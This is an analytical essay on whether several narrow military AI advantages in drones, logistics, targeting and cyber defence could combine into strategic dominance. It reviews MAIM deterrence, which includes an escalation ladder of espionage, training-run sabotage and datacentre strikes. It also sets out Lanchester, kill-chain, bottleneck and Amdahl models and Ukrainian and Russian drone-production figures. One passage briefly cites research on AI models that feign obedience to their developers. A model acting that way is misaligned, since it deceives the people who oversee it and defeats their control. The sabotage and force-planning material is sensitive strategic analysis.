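# Whether many narrow military AI advantages can add up to strategic dominance

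## How AI deterrence proposals treat ordinary military AI

Armed forces use artificial intelligence (AI) for many separate jobs, such as steering drones, scheduling deliveries of fuel and ammunition, sorting satellite and radar data, and searching military networks for intruders. Most of these tools improve work that armies already did, and rival states usually respond by building similar ones. A separate body of writing, most of it from 2025 and 2026, addresses the danger that one state might build a general AI system capable enough to dominate every other state. Several writers propose that states deter such an attempt, if necessary by threatening to wreck the project.

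Proposals for AI deterrence concentrate on large AI projects and leave ordinary military AI alone, because no single drone programme or supply-planning tool seems likely to overturn the balance of power. But a state that led its rival in drones, logistics, intelligence and network defence at the same time might win a war that none of those leads would have won alone, and the rival might never have thought any one of them worth a confrontation. Very little published work addresses this possibility directly, so the case for it has to draw on arguments made for other purposes.

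Narrow military AI is AI that a military builds or adapts for one task, such as guiding drones, scheduling supplies or sorting sensor data. Even a general language model counts as narrow when an army adapts it to plan convoys. *Stop Saying "AI"* (2026) supports dividing the field by task. It compares AI to electricity or the combustion engine, and argues that debate should focus on discrete systems and their uses instead of "military AI" as a whole. A frontier project is a large, concentrated effort to build a general AI model more capable than any that exists. Decisive superiority is the ability to defeat a rival's conventional forces with losses one can bear, whatever the rival does short of using nuclear weapons.

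### What MAIM deters, and by what threat

The most prominent deterrence proposal is Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), a term Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang introduced in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025). Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, a research organisation; Schmidt is a former chief executive of Google; and Wang led the data company Scale AI when the paper came out. Their concern is superintelligence, which they define as AI vastly better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. They argue that a state that builds such a system endangers every state if it loses control of it, and endangers its rivals if it keeps control. Rivals therefore have a motive to stop the project before it succeeds, and the expectation that they will do so should discourage anyone from trying.

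The name alludes to mutual assured destruction, the nuclear stand-off in which each side can destroy the other even after absorbing a first strike. But under MAIM, states threaten to disable a project before it yields a weapon, whereas under nuclear deterrence they threaten to retaliate after an attack. In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) compare MAIM to American efforts to stop Iran's nuclear programme. They add that the threat can work even if nobody can prove who carried out the sabotage, since the developer loses the project either way.

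The threat escalates in steps. States begin with espionage, which Hendrycks considers easy at present. In the 2025 podcast *Dan Hendrycks on National Security in the Age of Superintelligent AI* (Frazier, Hendrycks and Patja), he gave the example of an undisclosed flaw in Slack, the workplace messaging software, that could let a foreign service read most of what happens inside the leading American AI companies. Covert sabotage comes next, such as degrading a training run, the long computation that produces a model. Overt cyberattacks follow, against a datacentre or the power plant that feeds it. The next step is physical strikes on datacentres, which Hendrycks and colleagues think states will probably not need. A reply to Hendrycks's commentary on the paper, *On the Rationality of Deterring ASI*, quotes the passage on the last step: in dire circumstances, states may climb existing escalation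 ladders or threaten assets unrelated to AI.

Hendrycks and colleagues regard MAIM partly as a description of the present situation and partly as something states must maintain. They recommend that governments communicate the escalation ladder clearly, put AI infrastructure far from cities and let rivals see into datacentres, and they warn against hardening AI facilities in ways that rivals would read as escalation. These recommendations assume that rivals have a facility to target. Frontier development provides one because it needs billions of dollars' worth of hardware, in buildings so large and hot that, as Hendrycks and Khoja point out, developers cannot easily put them underground. Ten thousand drones, or a planning program running on ordinary army servers, do not give rivals a comparable target.

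The proposal also depends on what kind of advantage states fear. Hendrycks and colleagues describe two levels, the first of which is "subnuclear dominance", where a state could project power widely and subdue its adversaries while nuclear deterrence still held. Their examples of weapons that might confer it are a cyberweapon that could suddenly and comprehensively destroy a country's critical infrastructure, exotic electromagnetic-pulse devices, and "next-generation drones". The second level, a "strategic monopoly", would also upend the nuclear balance and leave rivals subject to one state's will. A state might reach it by making the oceans transparent to expose missile submarines, locating every mobile launcher, or building a missile defence that stops retaliation. In *On the Rationality of Deterring ASI*, Hendrycks calls undermining nuclear deterrence "a high bar".

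Decisive superiority is close to subnuclear dominance, but many writers on advanced AI have a larger advantage in mind. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) describes a "decisive strategic advantage" as a lead that one actor can consolidate indefinitely and turn into lasting global advantage. One of its sources, the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner, expects such a lead to prevail even against nuclear deterrents. Katzke and Futerman (2024) likewise hold in *The Manhattan Trap* that superintelligence would give a decisive military advantage only if it could defeat nuclear deterrence. Better drones, supply and network defence could together win a conventional war even if every enemy missile submarine stayed hidden. That combination would meet the definition of decisive superiority but fail both stricter tests.

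It is unclear how far MAIM covers subnuclear dominance. In a table of threats and responses, Hendrycks and colleagues list deterrence as the response to "destabilizing superweapons", a term they use to include subnuclear superweapons. In their conclusion, though, they predict retaliation only against a state that pursues a strategic monopoly. They do not discuss subnuclear dominance achieved without a superweapon.

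States that threaten sabotage must also make clear what they will leave alone, so Hendrycks and colleagues advise them to distinguish destabilizing AI projects from acceptable uses, such as running AI services for consumers. They single out one activity for deterrence, an "intelligence recursion", in which fully autonomous AI systems carry out AI research and each generation designs the next. Critics doubt that rivals could reliably observe such a recursion, and AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) develops this objection. Drone guidance and supply planning are very different from both consumer services and an intelligence recursion.

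### Drones, command systems and the rest of the military list

Besides deterrence, Hendrycks and colleagues propose nonproliferation, which means keeping dangerous capabilities from terrorists, and competitiveness, which means strengthening states' economies and armed forces with AI. Military AI falls under competitiveness. They urge governments to secure drone supply chains, to use AI in cyber offence, and to put it into command and control (the systems through which commanders receive information and issue orders), on the condition that people keep meaningful control. They do not present any of these measures as a provocation. They describe AI-enabled weapons as increasingly essential to military strength, and write that competitiveness "requires an expansion of drone manufacturing". The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #49*, which summarises the paper, adds intelligence systems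 to the list.

The authors also see ordinary competition as a substitute for a race to superintelligence. In their conclusion, they want to channel great-power rivalry into power and resilience, though their example is the domestic manufacture of AI chips. Hendrycks told Frazier and colleagues that states that gave up the race to superintelligence could still compete in robotics, in chips or "in drones or what have you". He likened this to the later Cold War, when the superpowers went on competing without trying to regain a nuclear monopoly.

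The strategy describes next-generation drones as a possible source of subnuclear dominance, but it also recommends drone production as a form of competition. It does not specify the number or capability at which that production would become a source of dominance. This omission matters little if dominance would require a breakthrough, but more if a state could achieve it by building more drones each year and improving the software that guides them.

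The paper's list of military priorities omits logistics and cyber defence, so the view that rivals can tolerate them is an inference, though one with some support. Hendrycks and Khoja contrast sole possession of superintelligence with "many traditional military capability asymmetries", which they call "costly but bearable". Better supply planning looks like a clear example of the latter. It destroys nothing by itself, civilian freight companies use similar software, and armies have always tried to move supplies faster than their enemies. Rivals have a further reason to tolerate cyber defence because it protects systems instead of attacking them, and Hendrycks and colleagues favour the spread of technologies that help defenders more than attackers. This reason is weaker when the protected networks belong to a frontier project, because good defences would also weaken a rival's threat of sabotage.

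Hendrycks's answers in the podcast suggest that these judgements depend on whether a capability threatens a rival's ability to retaliate with nuclear weapons. When Frazier suggested that superhuman skill in cyberattack or biological weapons alone would be enough to trigger MAIM, Hendrycks replied that it would depend. He said that biological weapons attract terrorists more than superpowers and probably would not prompt sabotage, that some cyber capabilities might, and that AI that revealed submarines and mobile launchers would be more destabilizing. Supply software, network defence and most drones do not threaten nuclear retaliation, and a lead in conventional war could grow very large without doing so.

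Other proposals have a similar focus. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) examines a "Threat of Sabotage" regime whose targets are projects to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that matches people across most intellectual work. Two responses from the research organisation RAND propose alternatives to sabotage. In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) want states to deter AI-fuelled conflict by becoming more resilient. In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, Mazarr recommends mutual restraint and assurance along with resilience. These researchers disagree with MAIM about the remedy, but they also worry about the arrival of a very capable general system.

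Fujimoto and Benz (2026), in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, define military AI arms control broadly, as diplomatic limits on military applications that pose substantial risks to public safety, strategic deterrence or the global balance of power. They cite MAIM as an example. A lead built up across many systems could fall within that definition, but their analysis concentrates on escalation, models that feign obedience to their developers and the gradual loss of human influence. Brookings' *Steps toward AI governance* examines how the United States and China could make AI-powered military crises less likely through joint statements, binding agreements and better communication. These measures could make a crisis safer without changing which side would win a war.

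### The accumulation argument

The idea that separate gains might together produce dominance is already present in the case for MAIM. Wildeford, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, summarises that case before criticising it: the first state with superintelligence could improve its cyber offence and defence, sharpen its battlefield strategy and speed up military research, and together these advances might amount to a decisive strategic advantage. Superintelligence supplies all the gains at once in that account. The accumulation argument keeps the combination and removes the superintelligence. It has five premises:

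1. Rivals tolerate each application of narrow military AI.
2. The gains from the applications combine into an aggregate advantage, which includes whatever they add to one another.
3. The combined lead lasts longer than rivals need to imitate it.
4. The lead is large enough to give decisive superiority.
5. States that watch only frontier projects will miss it.

If all five hold, a deterrence regime that aims to prevent dominance would have to track a state's military AI as a whole as well as its largest AI projects. Hendrycks and colleagues do not make this argument. They recognise that small steps can add up, but apply the idea to human control, which societies might lose by handing one task after another to AI systems.

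The case for tolerance rests mainly on the remarks about bearable asymmetries and on the absence of logistics and cyber defence from any published list of things to sabotage. This is evidence of what strategists write more than of what governments do, and it covers each application separately. A rival that expects to be much weaker in ten years may find a series of losses unbearable even if it could bear each one alone. Research on preventive attack (an attack made now because the attacker expects to be weaker later) is relevant to when that happens.

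Whether the gains combine depends on how the systems work together in the field. Faster targeting does little for an army that has run out of munitions, and a large drone force is more useful with a supply system that can keep it flying. The evidence here concerns the kill chain, the steps from finding a target to striking it and checking the result, and its bottlenecks. Studies of drones, logistics, intelligence and cyber defence show what each could contribute. In a preliminary assessment for RAND, Heitzenrater, Frelinger and colleagues (2026) organise the subject around four competitions: quantity against quality, hiding against finding, centralised against decentralised command, and cyber offence against cyber defence. Narrow military AI affects all four, and a gain in one does not necessarily help in the others.

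Katzke and Futerman give the main reason to doubt that a combined lead would last. They argue that advantage is relative, so if AI improves military power gradually, other states can develop and spread their own systems and keep rough parity. Only a very rapid or discontinuous leap would leave them no time to do so. They wrote this about general AI, but the point looks stronger for narrow tools, which rivals can watch in use and copy one at a time. It also creates a tension between the accumulation argument's premises about imitation and tolerance, since rivals tolerate these tools partly because they can build their own. The best reply for a defender of the argument is that copying a tool is much easier than reorganising an army around dozens of them. The record of how armed forces absorbed earlier technologies could support or undermine that reply.

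Opinions differ widely on how large the lead could be. Ferguson (2026), in *The Strategic Logic of the AI Arms Race*, comes closest to the accumulation worry, arguing that integrating AI, drones and robots could rapidly shift the global balance of power. He describes an American military that relies on expensive, vulnerable crewed ships, aircraft and tanks, and an American economy that has fallen far behind China's in robots and drones. On his account, the advantage would depend as much on manufacturing as on AI software. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) is more sceptical, arguing that military strength depends on numbers of weapons, including drones, so AI may not bring a decisive advantage quickly. That is a serious objection to the idea of a sudden AI breakthrough, but a weaker one to the accumulation argument, in which the lead builds up over years. Rivals would also have those years to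 respond. War games and comparisons of whole forces are better guides to the outcome than the performance of any one system.

Whether states would miss the combined advantage depends partly on what they can monitor. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* requires red lines that states can monitor, communicate clearly and tie to a specific unwanted action. Katzke and Futerman think superintelligence projects suit verification because they would be separate from civilian AI and the wider economy. Narrow military AI meets these conditions poorly because it consists of many small programmes and shares much of its technology with ordinary business. But intelligence agencies count each other's drones and study each other's exercises, so a rival would be unlikely to miss the individual advantages. The more likely problem is that states have no agreed point at which the combined advantage calls for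 a response. Analysts can estimate that advantage through net assessment, a structured comparison of two sides' forces that covers doctrine, training and likely interaction as well as equipment. Tying a threat of sabotage to the estimate is much harder, because the lead would be spread across an entire military.

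## How separate improvements combine into one advantage

The accumulation argument depends on separate gains combining into an advantage much larger than any one of them. Sometimes gains simply add. If two drone units fight in different sectors and one improves, the army gains only that unit's improvement. Gains multiply when one activity feeds another, as when one program finds targets and a second guides the weapons that hit them. A gain can also have no effect if something else was already limiting the army.

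Simple models of attrition, kill chains, bottlenecks and decision speed show when each of these happens. The figures below are hypothetical unless a source is named.

### Attrition and the weight of numbers

During the First World War the British engineer Frederick Lanchester worked out equations for a battle in which every unit can fire at any enemy unit. Let A and B be the numbers of units on the two sides, and let a and b be their effectiveness, meaning the rate at which one unit destroys enemies. Each side then loses units at a rate that depends on how many enemies are shooting and how well they shoot:

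dA/dt = −bB and dB/dt = −aA

Dividing one equation by the other gives dA/dB = bB/aA, or aA dA = bB dB. Integrating both sides shows that aA² − bB² stays constant throughout the battle. If that value is positive, side B runs out of units first. A side's fighting strength is therefore its effectiveness multiplied by the square of its numbers, a result known as the Lanchester square law.

Under Lanchester's square law, a force's strength grows with the square of its size, because a larger force fires more shots and also spreads the enemy's fire over more targets. Watkins derives the law and gives Lanchester's own example of a machine gunner who is as effective as sixteen riflemen. Replacing 1,000 riflemen takes 250 of these gunners, not the 63 or so that simple division gives, because the square root of sixteen is four.

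Heitzenrater and colleagues use this law to compare quantity with quality in their January 2026 RAND report, *How Artificial Intelligence Could Reshape Four Essential Competitions in Future Warfare*, which draws on historical cases and simple mathematics. ScienceBlog's *The Next War Will Be Won by Whoever Has the Most Expendable Robots* describes their air-combat example, in which 300 highly capable autonomous fighters, each nine times as lethal as an opposing aircraft, meet 950 cheaper aircraft. The capable fleet has a strength of 9 × 300² = 810,000 and the cheap fleet has 950² = 902,500, so the cheap fleet wins. By the same equations, it would have about 304 aircraft left.

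ScienceBlog describes the better fighters as able to kill nine aircraft for each one they lose. At that rate, 300 fighters could destroy 2,700 opponents, so the ratio cannot describe the outcome of this battle. In the square law, nine to one is the ratio between the kill rates of individual aircraft on each side. Over the whole battle, the cheap fleet loses about 646 aircraft while destroying 300, or roughly two for one. The result is also close. The fleets are evenly matched at 900 cheap aircraft, and against 850 the capable fleet would win with about 99 left.

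The wider finding in favour of quantity depends on two assumptions, one about lethality and one about cost. The RAND researchers take the nine-to-one ratio from 1945, when Germany's Me 262 jet fought the propeller-driven American P-51D Mustang, and suggest that no side is likely to do much better against a sophisticated opponent. This is a single case, and Allied pilots caught many of the jets during take-off and landing, when their speed was little help.

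The researchers estimate that a crewed Chinese J-20 costs 4.7 times as much as a robotic fighter similar to the experimental XQ-58 Valkyrie. The price of 300 crewed fighters would then buy 1,410 robotic ones, well above the 900 needed to offset a nine-to-one disadvantage in lethality. More generally, the cheaper fleet wins at equal spending if the price ratio is higher than the square root of the lethality ratio. AI lowers the cost because an autonomous aircraft needs no life support, ejection seat or pilot training, and an air force can keep it in storage for years, like a missile. In the past, the side that relied on numbers had to spend more in total to overcome better aircraft.

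However, cost estimates for new kinds of aircraft are uncertain. CSIS's *Updating Augustine's Law* gives an example from spaceflight, in which a standard NASA model estimated the development cost of SpaceX's Falcon 9 rocket at $3.977 billion, about ten times what the company spent. A similar overestimate for drones would favour the cheap fleet. But if robotic fighters turned out to be only three times cheaper than their opponents, the advantage at equal spending would disappear.

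The Mitchell Institute (2020), an American airpower research group, questions whether cheap and expensive aircraft are substitutes. It recommends buying low-cost drones in significant numbers to complement stealth aircraft. Because these drones carry modest payloads, it expects them to be most valuable in supporting roles such as electronic warfare and surveillance, where they would make the other aircraft more effective.

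The square law also holds only under strict conditions. *Applications of Lanchester's Square Law* (Mukherjee, 2017) lists several, including that losses depend only on the size and strength of the opposing force and that each shot kills only one soldier. If only a few aircraft can engage at a time, a fleet's strength is closer to its effectiveness multiplied by its number of aircraft. The capable fleet then has 2,700 against 950 and wins easily. It also wins if the cheap aircraft arrive in two equal waves. The 300 fighters would defeat the first 475 with about 255 left, and the next 475 with about 200 left. A large fleet therefore needs supply and command systems that can bring its aircraft to the same place at the same time, which is one way logistics software multiplies the value of drones.

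The law has matched real battles poorly. When analysts fitted Lanchester's equations to daily losses at Kursk and in the Ardennes, none of the standard versions fitted well, and quite different versions fitted about equally badly. Armies hide, retreat and hold back reserves, and their effectiveness changes from day to day. The US Army has continued to use modified forms of the equations in many of its simulations, but the simple version is more useful for identifying which factors matter most than for predicting who will win.

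With that caution, the square law shows how modest gains could change the winner's losses. The table starts with two equal forces that fight until one is destroyed, then adds advantages for one side.

| Change from an even start | Strength ratio | Share of the winner's force lost |
|---|---|---|
| Own units 20% more effective | 1.20 | 59% |
| Enemy units 20% less effective | 1.25 | 55% |
| 20% more units | 1.44 | 45% |
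| All three | 2.16 | 27% |

Each of the three advantages alone produces a victory with losses that few governments would accept, but together they cut the losses to about a quarter. The advantages could come from better guidance software, electronic jamming and an efficient drone factory, and a rival might tolerate all of them.

### Chains of steps that must all succeed

A strike fails if any link in the kill chain fails. The US Air Force counts six steps: find a possible target, fix its position, track it, choose a weapon and get approval, engage, and assess the result. If each step succeeds or fails independently of the others, the chance that the whole chain succeeds is the product of the six probabilities:

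P = p₁ × p₂ × p₃ × p₄ × p₅ × p₆

A six-step chain succeeds about 12% of the time if each step has a 0.7 probability of success. Raising every step to 0.8 lifts this to 26%. Perfecting one step and leaving the other five at 0.7 gives only 17%, so an army gains more from six modest improvements than from one large one. This directly supports the accumulation argument, because a rival looking at any single step would see only a change from 0.7 to 0.8.

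Still, most of the increase comes from the number of improvements rather than their effect on one another. Each improvement alone would raise overall success by about 1.7 percentage points. Adding six such gains would bring the total to 22%, and the remaining four points arise because the improvements multiply.

Figures for real kill chains are scarce and usually cover one step. *Constraint Breeds Lethality* (Ruzic, 2026) uses Russian data on the Lancet, a drone that circles over an area before diving onto a target. Russia claims that it hits its target 77.7% of the time. Even if that figure is accurate, a Lancet force with a 70% chance of success at each of the other five steps would complete only 13% of its kill chains. The 1991 Gulf War also shows the risk of judging a chain by its best-known step. Inkstick's *The Pentagon's AI Surge Is a Reckless, Unviable Defense Strategy* reports that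 the US General Accounting Office found no support in the air campaign for the claim that one laser-guided bomb would destroy one target. On average, the coalition dropped 11 tons of guided and 44 tons of unguided munitions for each target it destroyed.

The model's weakest assumption is that the steps succeed or fail independently. Clear weather helps a drone find, track and hit a target, and heavy jamming hinders all three. In the extreme case, where the six steps always succeed or fail together, raising each from 0.7 to 0.8 raises the whole chain from 70% to 80%. The chain is much more reliable than it would be with independent steps, but the improvement raises its success rate by only a seventh instead of more than doubling it. The more the steps share the same causes of failure, the less an army gains by improving all of them.

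Communications are the most obvious shared cause. *Four Battlegrounds for Artificial Intelligence* (Scharre, 2024) reported that human operators remotely piloted most of the drones in Ukraine, which made them completely dependent on the link to the operator. *AI and autonomy in contested operations* (Daniels, 2026) advises the US military to presume that most future operations will take place with poor connectivity or none. A force could have excellent software for every step and still lose most of the benefit when the enemy jams one link. Onboard autonomy would reduce that dependence, so its value extends well beyond the engagement itself.

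Networking can also create new failures. According to War on the Rocks' *Fog, Friction, and Thinking Machines*, a single machine-learning system is somewhat unpredictable, and the uncertainties compound when several operate together, especially when they also interact with an adversary's machines. A targeting program might perform well in trials with clean data but badly when its input contains another program's errors. Multiplying the success rates from separate trials would then overstate how well the combined system performs.

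### Bottlenecks

Suppose an army can find 1,000 targets a day, approve strikes on 300 of them, and supply munitions for 100. The number it strikes is the smallest of the three:

strikes per day = min(targets found, strikes approved, munitions available) = 100

If a force has only enough munitions for 100 strikes, software that finds 2,000 targets does not increase the number of strikes, and neither does a program that doubles the rate of approval. The only likely benefit is that planners can pick more valuable targets from a longer list. Doubling the supply of munitions would immediately double the number of strikes.

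Improvements that do nothing today can become valuable later. If the army raises its munitions supply to 1,000 a day, strikes rise to 300 and approval becomes the new limit. An approval program that was useless before could then raise strikes to 1,000. An army might build up idle capacity for years and see little change in its results until it removes the last constraint. Its present performance may therefore give rivals a poor idea of what it could do after one more improvement, even one as ordinary as a new munitions plant.

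Production is a constraint for the United States. The Stimson Center's *We Can't Buy Our Way Out* contends that American industry cannot build enough new systems to maintain current force levels, let alone provide the numbers that modern warfare requires. Steckler (2026) also identifies eight obstacles to using the technology in *Confronting the Barriers to AI Diffusion in the U.S. Military*. As long as such limits hold, a lead in targeting software may add little to American strength.

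The enemy has bottlenecks too, and exhausting one can produce a sudden gain. The enemy can shoot drones down only until it runs out of interceptor missiles, as Hamilton and Ochmanek (2020) note in *Operating Low-Cost, Reusable Unmanned Aerial Vehicles in Contested Environments*, a RAND study of networks of cheap drones. Suppose a defender has 500 interceptors and each destroys one drone. An attack by 500 drones only uses up the interceptors, but if 600 drones attack, 100 get through, and if 700 attack, 200 get through. Increasing the attack from 600 to 700 drones, or by 17%, therefore doubles the number that get through.

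Many models leave such limits out. *Findings on Mosaic Warfare from a Colonel Blotto Game* (Grana, Lamb and O'Donoughue, 2021) studies a force of many small, interchangeable parts using a game in which two players divide their resources among several contests. It suggests making the game more realistic by separating capabilities an army can reuse, such as sensors, from those that run out, such as missiles and bombs. This distinction matters for narrow military AI because a state can copy software at almost no cost but has to manufacture every missile, so a shortage of hardware will tend to limit an advantage in software.

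### Speed

Many claims for military AI concern how quickly forces can observe a situation, decide what to do and act. According to The Washington Times (2026), Scale AI, Alexandr Wang's former company, holds that strategic advantage will come from people and machines making faster decisions together, not from better jets, missiles or drone swarms alone. Scale AI sells AI to the military, so it has an interest in that conclusion.

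The effect of speeding up part of a process follows a formula that computer scientists call Amdahl's law. If a fraction f of the work becomes s times faster and the rest stays the same, then

overall speed-up = 1 / ((1 − f) + f/s)

If software makes 60% of a decision cycle ten times faster, the whole cycle runs 1/(0.4 + 0.06), or about 2.2, times faster. A ten-hour cycle falls to four hours and 36 minutes, including four hours for the part that the software did not speed up. Even infinitely fast software could make the whole cycle only 2.5 times faster.

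Recent trials have concentrated on planning, one part of the cycle. In an autumn 2025 experiment, the US Air Force tested AI tools from half a dozen companies against military personnel from the United States, Canada and Britain. *US Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in 'battle management'* (2026) lists some of the hypothetical problems, including planning an airstrike, rerouting aircraft from a damaged base and protecting a disabled ship. *The Machine Staff* (Richards and Arrington, 2026) describes an AI system at Nellis Air Force Base for building courses of action, the alternative plans from which a commander chooses. Success at such tasks could save hours of staff work, but it would not shorten the flight to the target or the time a ground crew needs to load weapons.

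Speed gains in different parts of the cycle reinforce each other. Suppose logistics software halves the four hours that the planning tools left untouched. By itself, this would cut the original cycle from ten hours to eight, a speed-up of 1.25. Combined with the planning tools, it would cut the cycle to two hours and 36 minutes, about 3.8 times as fast as the original. Multiplying the two separate speed-ups would give only 2.7.

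The combined effect can be greater still if the enemy moves. Suppose a mobile missile launcher changes position every three hours. An army with only the planning tools needs more than four and a half hours to plan and carry out a strike, and an army with only the logistics software needs eight, so either would arrive too late. An army with both can strike before the launcher leaves. Neither tool would have alarmed the launcher's owner, and tests of each tool alone would have found no effect on this target.

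Because of these thresholds, a faster cycle sometimes makes no difference. An army with both tools will still miss the launcher if it moves every two hours, and even the slowest army will eventually reach a fixed target such as a bridge. Speed is decisive only when it lets an army overtake something the enemy is doing, so we can learn little about how much stronger an army has become from a general claim that AI makes it four times faster.

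### An enemy who responds

The calculations so far assume that the enemy's behaviour stays fixed, but a real enemy would adapt. The kill chain is particularly vulnerable to countermeasures because a loss at one step reduces the whole product. The army that raised all six steps from 0.7 to 0.8 increased its overall chance of success from 12% to 26%. If the enemy then uses decoys that cut the chance of finding a real target from 0.8 to 0.4, overall success falls to 13%, almost where it was before the six improvements.

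Such a countermeasure need not be expensive. An article in War on the Rocks describes how an army might combine decoys, fake signals and careful placement of its real equipment so that neither people nor machines can make sense of what they detect, which could leave sensor systems worth billions of dollars useless. Heitzenrater and colleagues likewise expect AI to help the side that hides as well as the side that searches.

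Adaptation can also change the kind of war that armies fight. Dougherty (2026) recalls in *Achieving Breakthrough* that the European armies of 1914 had prepared for a war of movement but were digging trenches within months. They dug in because new weapons had made soldiers in the open far easier to kill. Someone calculating from the firepower of early 1914 would have expected a quick and bloody decision instead of the four years of near-stalemate that followed. But both sides had the new weapons, so the case is weaker evidence about a war in which only one side has the advantage.

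The contest between measure and countermeasure tends to accelerate. Air & Space Forces Magazine reports on a study by the Center for Strategic and Budgetary Assessments, a Washington research organisation, of the networks that link sensors to weapons. As these networks became more sophisticated, each side responded to the other more quickly, until one side lost or changed the form of the competition. In the Vietnam War, the struggle between American strike aircraft and radar-guided air defences became so intense and costly that the United States turned to stealth, which made much of the radar less useful.

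This history suggests that a state that leads in ten applications within an existing style of war could lose the benefit if its rival finds a different style. But the leader can also change styles, and a broad base of AI tools might help it do so. Developing countermeasures takes time, money and knowledge of the capabilities to be defeated, so an army that has kept its combined capabilities hidden has an advantage in the first weeks of a war.

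### What modest gains would need to become a large advantage

Combining the models shows that the same software improvements can produce a large advantage or a slight one, depending on the supply of munitions. Suppose an army speeds up its decision cycle by a factor of 2.2 and can therefore attempt 2.2 times as many strikes. It also raises the success rate of each kill-chain step from 0.7 to 0.8. If nothing else limits it, it destroys about 4.8 times as many targets a day. To do so, it must launch about 3.7 times as many weapons, because it attempts more strikes and more of them get through the early steps. If it had only enough weapons for its original rate of strikes and cannot obtain more, only the gains at the last two steps help, and it destroys about 1.3 times as many targets.

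An opponent could also offset the larger figure by fielding more units. If 4.8 is treated as a gain in effectiveness, the square law implies that 2.2 times as many units could match it. Narrow military AI that improves decisions and accuracy is therefore much more threatening when the same state can also produce weapons in quantity. Osburg, Lathrop and colleagues (2026), in *Realizing the Promise of the Drone Revolution*, think that large numbers of cheap uncrewed systems could let the United States deter or defeat a major power with numerically superior forces. That depends on building and supplying them.

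The square law gives a rough estimate of the advantage a state needs for decisive superiority. If that means destroying the opponent while losing no more than a tenth of its own force, the state needs a strength ratio of about 5.3. Nine separate 20% gains in effectiveness, multiplied together, would almost reach that ratio. Twice the numbers and a single gain of about 30% would also come close. Neither route requires a breakthrough, but the nine gains must all work in the same battles and not depend on one vulnerable link, and the enemy must not be able to cancel them with a few cheap measures.

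Commanders also need to know how to use the combined advantage. *The Art of Swarming* (Jensen, 2026) argues that drone swarms can make offensives viable again against armies with cheap sensors and long-range weapons, provided that commanders have a clear operational concept for using them. Without one, an army may destroy many targets but gain little from it. *The Latest Chapter In American Military Muddling* (Arquilla, 2026) judges that American air power failed in the war on Iran even with the help of AI. Arquilla's argument is about what bombing can achieve, not whether AI made it more efficient, but decisive superiority depends on both.

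The advantage would shrink quickly if the rival copied the improvements. Copying five of the nine would reduce the strength ratio from 5.2 to 2.1 and raise the leader's expected losses from 10% to 28% of its force.

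## Drones in large numbers and the logistics behind them

Under Lanchester's square law, numbers matter more than any other advantage, and cheap drones are the easiest way to add numbers. But drones count only if they reach the battle in working order. Factories need motors and batteries to build them, trucks and ships have to carry them forward, and crews must launch them and get them past jammers and interceptors. AI makes a large difference to some of these steps and almost none to others.

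Most of the current evidence comes from the war between Russia and Ukraine, and nearly every figure comes from one of the two governments. Both have reasons to overstate how many drones they shoot down. Ukraine also has a reason to stress how many drones Russia can build, because it depends on foreign aid.

### Components and production

The most common drone in the war in Ukraine is the first-person-view (FPV) drone, a small aircraft that a pilot steers into its target through a video feed. In July 2026, President Volodymyr Zelensky said Ukraine produces 10 million drones of all kinds a year and set a target of 20 million (Struck-Feshchenko, *Zelensky Says Ukraine Produces 10 Million Drones a Year*, 2026). A month earlier, he had given 10 million as a forecast for the whole of 2026 (Костенко, *Цьогоріч Україна виготовить близько 10 млн дронів, але можемо подвоїти цю кількість*, 2026). An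 estimate in RBC-Ukraine's *Цьогоріч в Україні виробили 8-9 мільйонів FPV-дронів* (2026) puts this year's FPV production alone at 8 to 9 million. That is compatible with the 10 million total, but neither figure is broken down by factory.

Purchases are easier to check than production. Ukraine's defence ministry says that deliveries to its procurement agency rose to almost 3.7 times their level in the same period of 2025, an increase of about 270%. The headline of Powers's *Ukraine's drone production jumps 370% in 2026, says defense ministry* (2026) overstates the increase and presents one agency's deliveries as production. Long-range drones are a much smaller category. Ukraine was building about 300 a day in August and planned to reach 1,000 a day, according to Militarnyi's *Ukraine Plans to Launch 1,000 Long-Range Drones Per Day Against Russia* (2026).

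Russia's main long-range drone is the Geran, its version of the Iranian Shahed, which flies hundreds of kilometres and explodes on its target. Ukrainian military intelligence estimates that Russia makes about 10,000 long-range drones a month, including unarmed decoys and reconnaissance models. According to NV's *Russia's missile stockpile steady at pre-autumn levels despite wave of strikes* (2026), about 4,000 of these are jet-powered Gerans, 2,000 are the standard propeller-driven model and the rest are other types. But UNITED24 Media's *Russia Has 10,000 Attack Drones Stockpiled* puts jet-powered production at 2,000 a month, and Euromaidan Press' *Russia builds 3,000 jet drones monthly to counter Ukrainian interceptors, HUR says* reports an earlier estimate of 3,000 from the same intelligence agency.

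Ukrainian figures suggest that either the lowest of these estimates, 2,000 a month, is too low or Russia had built up a considerable stock before the autumn. Ukraine counted 2,730 jet-powered drones in September and claimed to have shot down 2,688 in October. For November, *Ukrainian Armed Forces OWA UAV attacks in Russia* (2026), a tally of official claims by the blogger Owl Insight, implies about 2,800 launched at night. If the Ukrainian counts are right, Russia used at least 8,200 in three months, but factories producing at the lowest estimate would have supplied only 6,000.

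Russia plans to expand drone production further. *Russia plans to spend $12 billion on jet-powered drones, loitering munitions* (Fratsyvir, 2026) reports Zelensky's claim that internal Russian documents allocate that sum for next year. Leaked papers from the state nuclear company Rosatom, described in *Russia's secret drone math* (Vivdych, 2026), suggest that one carbon-fibre plant could supply 28,000 more airframes a year and raise output by 78% by 2029. If those 28,000 airframes account for the 78% increase, the baseline is about 3,000 drones a month, half the 6,000 Gerans in NV's breakdown.

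The United States buys far fewer drones than Ukraine says it produces. The US Drone Dominance Program aims to acquire more than 200,000 small drones by 2027, and Ukraine claims to make that many in little more than a week. The program has a budget of $1.1 billion, according to dpa-AFX's *War Department Buys 30000 Drones, Ordering 60,000 More* (2026). *Pentagon unveils top performers in latest ‘Gauntlet’ for Drone Dominance Program* (Harper, 2026) reports orders for about 30,000 drones after a first competition and plans for 60,000 more after a second.

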